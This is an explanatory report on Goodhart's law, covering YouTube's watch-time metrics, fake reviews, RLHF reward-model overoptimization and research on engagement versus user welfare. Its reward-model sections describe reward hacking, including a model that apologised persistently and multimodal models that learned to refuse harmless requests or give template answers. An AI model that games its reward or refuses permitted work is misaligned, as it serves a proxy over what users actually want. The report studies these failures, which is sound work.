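# Goodhart's law in markets: when a measured preference stops tracking what people want

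## What does it mean for a measured preference to stop tracking what people want?

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with a goal once people use the measure as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. Others have since applied the idea to university audits, product ratings and the training of AI systems. Many such measures come from markets, because clicks, purchases, ratings and bids are easy to record and seem to show what people want.

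The goal here is what people want from a system, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. A measured preference is a proxy that comes from people's behaviour or reports, such as the minutes they spend watching videos.

YouTube has used several measures of what viewers want. Its *Recommendations* page says the company aims to help people find videos "they want to watch and that will give them value". Nobody can observe that value directly. For some years the software counted every click in a video's favour. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, by Cristos Goodrow of YouTube (2021), recounts how the company learned in 2011 that a click did not mean anyone had watched. Goodrow describes a tennis fan who wants footage of a Wimbledon match, clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match, then clicks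 on the next video and finds the same thing.

In 2012 YouTube began optimizing for watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube reasoned in its post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. More watching also meant more chances to earn revenue. But watch time is also a proxy for what people want. Goodrow admits he stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company believed watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube now also asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

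That still leaves open whose goal it is. Goodrow notes that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend it. The proxy and the goal also do not always diverge. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-type videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The effect is small and the figure is the company's own, but it is a reminder that an imperfect proxy can serve well enough for a long time. Proxy failure begins when increasing the proxy no longer advances the goal, or sets it back.

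### Goodhart, Campbell and the popular wording

Goodhart had central banks in mind. In the early 1970s many of them tried to control inflation by targeting the amount of money in the economy. Statisticians count money in several ways, and each country tended to pick the version that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018) being struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the versions the banks had targeted. The governor of the Bank of Canada reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Britain had adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) Goodhart described the experience of running it as troublesome.

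At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated the observation as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and it rested on limited evidence and no deeper theory. He later connected it with the Lucas critique, the argument that a change of policy changes how people behave, so relationships in old data are a poor guide to the new policy's effects. Goodhart also noted that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation to claim a success.

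The American social psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes, arguably before Goodhart did. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his version: the more a quantitative social indicator is used for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more its use will tend to damage the activity it was supposed to track. Campbell illustrated both effects with American police departments that were judged by the share of crimes they solved. Officers left complaints unrecorded, which made the statistic unreliable. Burglars could also earn lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed, which undermined justice.

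The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities. It is broader than Goodhart's own remark, which was about statistical relationships that a policymaker tries to exploit.

Neither wording implies that anyone ends up worse off. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that if a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, scores on two different tests will probably agree less closely than before, yet the overall outcome need not be worse than if the teacher had done nothing. A weaker correlation is a warning sign of proxy failure, but whether people are worse off has to be checked separately.

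### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the term "Goodhart's law" covers several different faults. In their basic model, a decision-maker cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and so keeps options with M above some threshold. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a system searches for, or is rewarded for, high values of the proxy. They distinguish four ways G and M can diverge, and say that these often occur together.

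Regressional failure requires only noise. If M equals G plus a random error, picking the highest scores also favors large positive errors. For example, an online shop might list its best-rated products first. In this invented case, true quality on the five-star scale averages 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the displayed rating adds an independent error that averages zero and has the same standard deviation. Both are normally distributed. Quality then accounts for half the variance in ratings, so a product that shows 4.7 stars has an expected quality of 3.5 + ½ × (4.7 − 3.5) = 4.1. A shopper who buys it can still expect better quality than from a random choice, but lower quality than the rating shows, even if nobody has cheated.

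A statistical correction can remove the predictable disappointment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) recommend a Bayes estimate, which pulls noisier scores further towards the typical value. This adds no new information about the products, but it can improve the choice when some have a handful of reviews and others have thousands, because it then changes their order. How far ratings exceed quality among the top-rated products depends on how often large errors occur, and with some kinds of error, choosing more selectively no longer brings any gain.

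In causal failure, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. eBay paid search engines to show its advertisements, and people who clicked on them did tend to buy. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis used large field experiments at the company to measure the advertisements' own effect. Advertisements attached to brand keywords had no measurable short-term benefit, probably because someone who types a company's name into a search engine already means to go there, and that intention leads to both the click and the purchase. For other keywords, the advertisements did influence new and infrequent users, but most of the money went on frequent users whose purchases they did not affect, and the average return was negative. The goal in this case was the firm's own profitable sales, and even a firm with plenty of data and a strong interest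 in the answer could misread such a correlation until someone ran the experiment.

Extremal failure appears when selection pushes the proxy out of the range in which people learned to trust it. The original rule may have been too simple, with errors too small to notice in ordinary cases. Or the relationship itself may change past some point, as when a gauge reads too low because the wind exceeds its range. Watch time is a plausible example. A fan who watches twenty minutes of match highlights and a few seconds of commentary has shown fairly clearly which they valued more. The same inference is much weaker for somebody in a fifth hour of viewing. Jim McFadden and Goodrow, who both worked on YouTube's recommendations, said in a news report published by Arab News that the company's survey-based measure was meant to prevent the bad feeling that can follow many hours of uninspired programmes.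 Establishing the effect properly would require satisfaction figures for each length of viewing. Demski and Garrabrant consider this mechanism especially worrying because weak optimisation may give no sign of it.

The last mechanism, adversarial failure, involves other people with goals of their own. M still equals G plus another term, but now somebody chooses that term. Amazon sellers, for example, recruit shoppers in private Facebook groups to buy a product and leave a five-star review in exchange for a refund, sometimes with a payment on top. *The Market for Fake Reviews* tracked products whose sellers did this and found a significant but short-lived rise in average rating and in the number of reviews. Some of these sellers had products that already had many reviews and high ratings. The researchers used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate cause from coincidence,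 and found that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales, which helps explain why sellers do it.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial mechanisms tend to appear in roughly that order as optimisation pressure rises. The order makes sense for a machine searching on its own for better options. But a market has sellers with their own interests from the start, so adversarial failure can occur without a powerful optimiser.

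*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to Manheim and Garrabrant's classification on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that regressional failure does not feel like something the original law was about. The second objection seems historically right, since a rating is noisy before anybody puts pressure on it, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that their categories do not match what the early authors discussed. The distinctions are still useful in practice, because averaging over more reviews reduces noise but is little help if the additional reviews are fake.

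### Ratings as the target of an AI model

Few people fill in a survey after every video, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it gets to predict how other viewers would respond. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of AI assistants similarly train a model to predict how people would rate a response, then train the assistant to produce responses with high predicted ratings.

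The developer starts with a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, and has it write two or more answers to the same request. People mark the answer they prefer. From a large number of such comparisons the developer fits a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. A common method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

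P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either one, and if answer A leads by two points, about 88% of raters would choose it. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits the optimisation pressure.

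RLHF therefore relies on two proxies. The ratings stand in for what users want, and the reward model's scores stand in for the ratings. Errors in the scores are easier to find than errors in the ratings. YouTube checks its model's predictions against survey responses held back from training, and an AI developer can do the same with raters' comparisons. Such tests can't detect when an answer that raters sincerely like misleads them.

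### Three ways a market enters

In this report, "market-based objective" means a target that comes from a market signal, competition for customers, or a contract that pays based on a measured outcome. It is not an established term.

The simplest arrangement uses a price or a sales figure as the goal. A shop might program its recommendation software to show each visitor whatever will bring in the most revenue. Because buyers give up money for what they get, a purchase shows that the buyer's willingness to pay, the most they would give up for the product, was at least the price, but not whether they were glad of the product a month later.

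When suppliers compete on a measured preference, many firms or individuals put pressure on the measure at once, and none of them needs to have chosen it. By 2012, YouTube had heard from some creators who made their videos shorter so that viewers would finish more of each one, and from others who made theirs longer to collect more minutes. Both groups were changing their work to suit a measure they had misunderstood. YouTube told them that these tactics might well not work, because its software took into account how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

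Contracts explicitly tie money to the measure. Economists call the party that sets the reward the principal and the party that acts to earn it the agent. In an American experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged pupils for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. Agents can also neglect whatever part of the job the contract leaves out. This problem has long been familiar in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired result.

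The same problem can arise in betting markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if a stated event happens. A price of 70 cents suggests a chance of roughly 70%. Some economists have proposed using such prices to choose between policies, adopting the one under which traders expect a stated measure to be higher. Traders make money by forecasting the number that someone eventually records. If that number is a poor guide to what the public wants, even an accurate market will be a poor guide too. A trader who can influence the recorded number can also profit by moving it in favor of their bet.

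The same measure can be used in more than one of these ways. YouTube's recommendation software targeted watch time while creators competed for it, and Fortune reported that the company used such corporate metrics to help decide staff pay.

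## When does pushing harder on a proxy make the real outcome worse?

When a system searches harder for high values of a proxy, the goal may rise more slowly than the proxy, stop rising, or fall. Which happens depends on how large the proxy's rare errors can get, whether bad options tend to have bigger errors than good ones, and whether raising the proxy uses up something the goal also needs. Researchers have worked out several of these cases exactly, and since 2022 they have measured the effect in AI models.

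### Normally distributed errors

Suppose a proxy M is the sum of the goal G and an independent error, each normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A buyer picks the option with the highest M out of 1,000. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6. On average, half of that score comes from the goal and half from the error, so the buyer gets about 2.3 of the goal. A buyer who could see G directly would get about 3.2.

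The buyer still does much better than with a random option, which is worth zero on average. Searching harder also continues to pay. With a million options, the winning score averages about 6.9 and the goal about 3.4. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal errors, which for means of zero is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

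The fraction is always positive, so with errors of this kind a higher proxy always means a higher expected goal.

The gap between 4.6 and 2.3 is the regressional failure described earlier, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. It does more damage when some estimates are noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, gives an example with five actions that are each worth $10 and five that each lose $20. The estimates have a standard deviation of $2 for the first five and $100 for the other five. Someone who takes the highest estimate will choose one of the losing actions about nine times in ten. A Bayes estimate prevents this if the chooser knows how noisy each figure is, but the article cautions that a very wide search will also select for any mistakes in that correction.

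### Errors with heavy tails

If errors follow a normal distribution, extreme ones are so rare that a very high proxy score nearly always comes partly from doing well on the real goal. This changes if the errors have a heavy tail, which means that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks slowly as x grows. Under a power law, for example, doubling x always divides that chance by the same number.

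*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) compares several kinds of error. In its simplest case, the goal G is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the independent error follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is heavier than a normal one but lighter than a power law. As the score needed for acceptance rises, the average goal of the accepted options rises at first and then levels off. Suppose the error averages 0.1 and a buyer accepts only scores above a threshold m greater than 1. A worthless option (G = 0) needs an error above m to pass, and a perfect option (G = 1) needs an error above m − 1. The perfect option is about 22,000 times likelier to have the error it needs, whatever m is, so raising m doesn't change the mix of options that pass, and their average goal stays at about 0.9.

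When errors follow a power law, the better option loses its advantage as the threshold rises. In one of the cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x^2.5. To pass a threshold of 100, the perfect option needs an error above 99 and the worthless one needs an error above 100. The perfect option is therefore only about 2.5% likelier to pass, and a high score is almost no guide to the goal. As the buyer becomes more selective, the average goal rises, peaks, and then falls back towards 0.5, the average from a random choice.

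The real outcome can peak while selection is still mild. By their rough rule for such errors, if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9 across all options, selecting anything narrower than about the top half may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But heavy-tailed errors do no lasting damage if the goal has a heavier tail. When the errors and the goal both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the highest scores come mostly from excellent options, and the proxy becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter.

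*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version of both results. As the threshold rises, the expected goal returns to its ordinary average if the independent error has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter. The expected goal instead grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit.

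### Back to average, or below it

"Catastrophic" in that title means that the goal ends up no higher than if nobody had optimised anything. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier blog post from the same project, objected that a return to the starting point "isn't very bad". The authors replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill while learning a new one. They added that in their model the goal can't end up below its average. If errors are independent of the goal, an option with a higher G is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as one with a lower G, because it needs a smaller error to pass.

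Selection can drive the goal below its average only if the errors depend on the goal, with large errors more common among bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse options. As the proxy threshold rises, the expected goal falls without limit. Something similar could happen in an online shop if the sellers of the worst products bought the most fake reviews.

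Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and name the possible outcomes of very strong selection:

- In the "benign" case, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options shrinks to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum. The normal example with 1,000 options belongs here.
- In the "weak" case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
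- In the "strong" case, the goal sinks to its minimum.

If the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum, they say that Goodhart's law does not apply. Their use of "strong" differs from that of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who had already used the word for any case in which further selection lowers the goal. The power-law example that falls back to 0.5 is therefore strong in the 2024 paper and weak in the 2025 one.

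Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, dependence between them makes little difference and the outcome is still benign. In their strong example, the goal cannot go below zero and the error tends to be larger when the goal is small. Selecting for a high score then mostly selects for a large error, and so for a small goal. The goal collapses faster here when the error's tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest.

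Strict selection can also work badly with light-tailed errors if the errors depend on the goal. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes a normally distributed goal and a proxy that has sizeable normal errors for options within one standard deviation of the average and no error for the rest. Excellent options get accurate scores, but some ordinary options get positive errors large enough to outscore them. Under strict selection, the expected goal therefore ends up no higher than one standard deviation above average. If every option had the same kind of error, stricter selection would keep raising the goal, so making the proxy more accurate for the best options has made the result worse.

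Another commenter doubted that independent errors are realistic, because a proxy usually fails when circumstances change, not at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated one such failure. A user's taste drifts towards whatever they have already watched, and a recommendation program adjusts its choices when the user asks for more or less of something. The designers know the user's original taste but underestimate how quickly it drifts. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the correlation between estimated and actual satisfaction was 0.8, but the version with the highest estimate delivered less than 2% of the satisfaction that the best version did. The model is very simple, and the researchers don't treat it as strong evidence about real recommendation systems. It does show that picking the candidate with the highest estimate can give a terrible result even when estimated and actual satisfaction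 are well correlated across all candidates.

### Proxies that leave out something people value

The real outcome can also get worse when the proxy has no random error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources.

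Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because user attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder and costlier, and well-being is the hardest. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

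Suppose, using invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Total utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, utility rises at first and peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The system continues past this point because the proxy can still rise. If no attribute can go below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, and diversity and well-being at zero. Total utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the proxy rose the whole way.

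Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing a fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition, for example when each attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resource as it grows, and the extra utility tends to zero. This example also assumes that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and that each further unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

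The second condition matters just as much. If something had kept diversity and well-being from falling below 4 in the example, total utility would have ended at about 19.7, higher than where it started. A minimum standard for what the proxy leaves out can therefore be enough to make a crude proxy useful.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because the model assumes that improving any attribute always requires a tradeoff. Some real changes improve several things at once. When YouTube demoted tabloid-type videos, for instance, watch time rose slightly. The model seems to fit better once a system has made the easy improvements and is dividing up something fixed, such as the hours in a viewer's evening.

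In the same model, there are two ways to avoid this harm. If the machine can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in the proxy is a real gain, but it is hard to protect a long list of things nobody has written down. Alternatively, the designer can keep changing the proxy to cover the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up.

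### Reaching a limit in reinforcement learning

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. The points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces. The true reward and the proxy reward each have a direction, and a policy earns more of a reward the further its point lies in that reward's direction.

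Training on the proxy starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. The true reward also rises if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. Eventually the path hits a face of the shape and has to turn to follow it. The proxy reward continues to rise, though more slowly, but the true reward falls if the path is now more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction. The path turns again at each new face, and any of these turns could make the true reward fall.

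This picture leads to a rule for early stopping. Suppose the designer is confident that the true reward's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's direction. The true reward can then fall only if the path has turned more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction, which means the proxy's gain per unit of distance has dropped below sin θ times its initial rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the designer should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half its initial rate.

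Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds, such as grids that a program has to cross, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented all of these falls, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of them would have continued to rise. It also offers no guarantee if the designer has underestimated θ. A designer who can tolerate an occasional bad result may do better to continue training.

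### Measurements on reward models

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses an example to show why the strength of the drift penalty in RLHF matters. A model can give three answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The third has a superficial feature that raises its score from the reward model, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If the starting model gives the third answer 1% of the time and the other two equally often (these frequencies are invented), average acceptability is 0.75. As the developer weakens the penalty, the model first stops giving the second answer, and the average rises to about 0.88. If the penalty weakens further, the model ends up giving the third answer almost every time, and the average falls to about 0.4.

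Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this pattern in 2022. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements of pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against these proxies. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

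They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model. The gold score R then followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose that formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons generally led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

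Independent normal errors can't produce such a decline, as the formula for the mild case shows. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that one reward model accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the language model apologised persistently until its training collapsed.

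Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models for heavy tails and found that scores were mostly close to normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Together with the decline in the gold score, this suggests that errors that depend on the answer are a bigger problem than heavy tails in current reward models, though that could change with other sources of reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a KL divergence penalty offers little protection, because a model can reach a very high average score by very rarely giving an extreme answer and otherwise behaving exactly as before.

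Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall in true quality as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. But it doesn't happen with every imperfect proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every answer by the same amount, which does no harm because it still ranks the answers perfectly. Depending on the proxy's errors, true quality may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

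The decline can be large. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that work with more than one kind of input. During training, one small model's proxy reward rose steadily while its answers got worse on an independent check, and the rate of reward hacking reached 42.6%. Some models learned to refuse harmless or ambiguous requests, and others gave template answers whatever the input.

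Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is now the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It implies that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A smaller K leaves some of the possible improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Extra data helps, but slowly. By this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 17%.

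These experiments can locate the peak because they can check results against the gold reward. Developers normally have no such check on what users want. For this reason, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance, so developers should limit optimisation on principle. They also think it plausible that strong optimisation does harm by default, since a system that serves complex human preferences can go wrong in many ways that its proxy doesn't cover. This second argument is weaker, because the harmful cases in the mathematics need particular kinds of error, and Maier and colleagues accept that nobody can tell in advance whether a given system has them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, lists working out when it is safe to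 optimise a proxy among the field's most important open problems.

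## Why can a person's own choices misreport what they want?

Companies usually infer what their users want from what those users do. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. The inference can be wrong even if the data are accurate and nobody is cheating. People sometimes act on an impulse they would overrule on reflection. They may also choose something sensibly, given what everyone else is doing, and still wish that nobody had it.

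### Impulse and reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could take this as a request for more, but the guest may be hoping someone will move the bowl.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers: an impulsive system 1, which reacts to the item it has just seen, and a reflective system 2, which thinks ahead. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, so they define welfare as system 2's utility minus what the user could have gained by doing something else. They also assume that the platform only wants to make users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users, not from chasing advertising revenue.

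The user sees one item at a time, such as a video or a post. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance, after each item, that system 1 moves on to the next one before system 2 can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

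Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it and each one costs W. On average, a session contains 1/(1 − q) items that system 2 wanted and p/(1 − p) that it did not. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place, and stays away if it expects negative welfare.

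In the simplest case q is zero, so system 2 wants one item and leaves at the first opportunity. The average session is then 1/(1 − p) items. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, consumption rises from 2 items to 10. Suppose W is 1 and the one item the user came for is worth 12 (an invented figure). The user's welfare then falls by four-fifths, from 12 − 2 = 10 to 12 − 10 = 2, even though the platform records a fivefold increase in engagement.

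When p reaches about 0.917, the average session is 12 items and welfare is zero. If p goes any higher, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, engagement peaks exactly where welfare reaches zero. The platform's engagement figures therefore improve steadily until the user suddenly stops visiting.

### When more engagement does mean more welfare

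If p is zero, sessions get longer only because system 2 wants more, so engagement is a good guide to welfare. But a platform can't observe p. Suppose W is 1, v is 3, q is 0.5 and p is zero. The average session is two items and welfare is 4. The platform then tests two changes. One raises q to 0.75, and the other keeps q at 0.5 but raises p to two-thirds. Both double the average session to four items, so a test that records only session length would score them equally, but the change in q raises welfare to 8 and the change in p lowers it to 2.

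Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, because something that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. Suppose q is 0.5, W is 1, and v rises with moreishness, p, according to v = 2 + 2p. As p goes from zero to 0.5, welfare rises from 2 to 3. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.84. Session length increases throughout, from 2 items when p is zero to 3 when p is 0.5 and about 7.4 when welfare reaches zero. This is the same rise and fall as in the reward-model experiments, although here the platform measures engagement perfectly.

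Kleinberg and colleagues also prove, more generally, that when the most engaging content is not the best for welfare, it must either be more moreish or hold system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second case can occur without any impulse, as when someone needs a long series of instructional videos because nobody offers a short one that would do.

Engagement is a reasonable target if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds α, and v always stays within β of some typical value v₀, maximising engagement costs the user at most

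2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α),

where T is the average session length for the content that is best for the user. Take v₀ = 3, W = 1 and a best session of five items, which gives welfare of about 10. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.1, the loss is at most about 1.2. If α is 0.5, it could be as much as 4.1.

A platform can also use other observations to work out which situation it is in. If users rate their satisfaction after each session, satisfaction should eventually fall with session length when p is greater than q, and eventually rise when q is greater. Longer sessions combined with fewer visits also suggest moreish content, as does a tendency for users to leave straight after a suggested break.

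The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p for any real platform. They also assume that users can predict how much they will gain or lose from a visit. Someone who underestimates their own impulsiveness could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off, and the platform would never get the warning that a sudden departure provides.

### Products that people use but wish did not exist

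Even a person with perfect self-control can make choices that don't reflect what they want. A student may use TikTok because everyone else on campus does, and being the only one without it would be worse. The student might still prefer that nobody used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap.

Let X be the share of other people who use a free product. Let u(1, X) be the value to a person of using it and u(0, X) the value of not using it, with zero as the value when nobody uses it. A person's choice to use the product shows only that u(1, X) is greater than u(0, X). They benefit from the product's existence only if u(1, X) is greater than zero. Economists have usually assumed that non-users are unaffected, which makes u(0, X) always zero and the two conditions the same. In a trap, u(1, X) is negative but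 u(0, X) is even lower, so people use a product that makes them worse off.

Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked active users of TikTok or Instagram for three valuations, each covering four weeks:

- how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else carried on
- how much they would need if all other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate for money
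- how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students to deactivate, including themselves.

To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that a computer would generate an offer, and that any chosen student who had accepted a lower amount would receive that offer. Students therefore couldn't raise the payment by inflating their price, and doing so could make them miss a deal they would have liked.

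| Average for active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user gains $55 from four weeks of access by the usual measure, but loses $24 from having TikTok on campus by the other. The gap between these figures implies that being the only one without it feels like a loss of about $79. Students who did not use TikTok were already missing out, and they would have paid an average of $65 for the others to leave the app.

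The middle row suggests that an agreement to quit would be hard to sustain. Even when everyone else was asked to leave, about 70% of users wanted money to leave too. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person does better by using the platform whatever the others do, but all may end up worse off.

The researchers also asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they stayed. Fear of missing out came up in 76% of the answers about Instagram and 40% of those about TikTok. A third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction or poor self-control, so impulse and social pressure can both keep people on a platform.

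Some students answered the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps, which put much less social pressure on people who don't use them. The apps' average value remained positive even when the question was about everyone deactivating. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without navigation apps. This makes it less likely that the wording alone produced the negative values for social media. But the value of navigation apps also fell significantly, though less than Instagram's, when the question changed from one account to everyone's. Some of the fall for social media may therefore reflect a dislike of technology companies, or of other people being on their phones.

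### How far the student results reach

The main sample included 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and 272 users of navigation apps. All were aged 18 to 30, and most were women. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to join a deactivation study. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed preferred a world without the platform, compared with 39% of those who refused. The averages are therefore probably too negative for students as a whole, and they may not apply to older adults or children.

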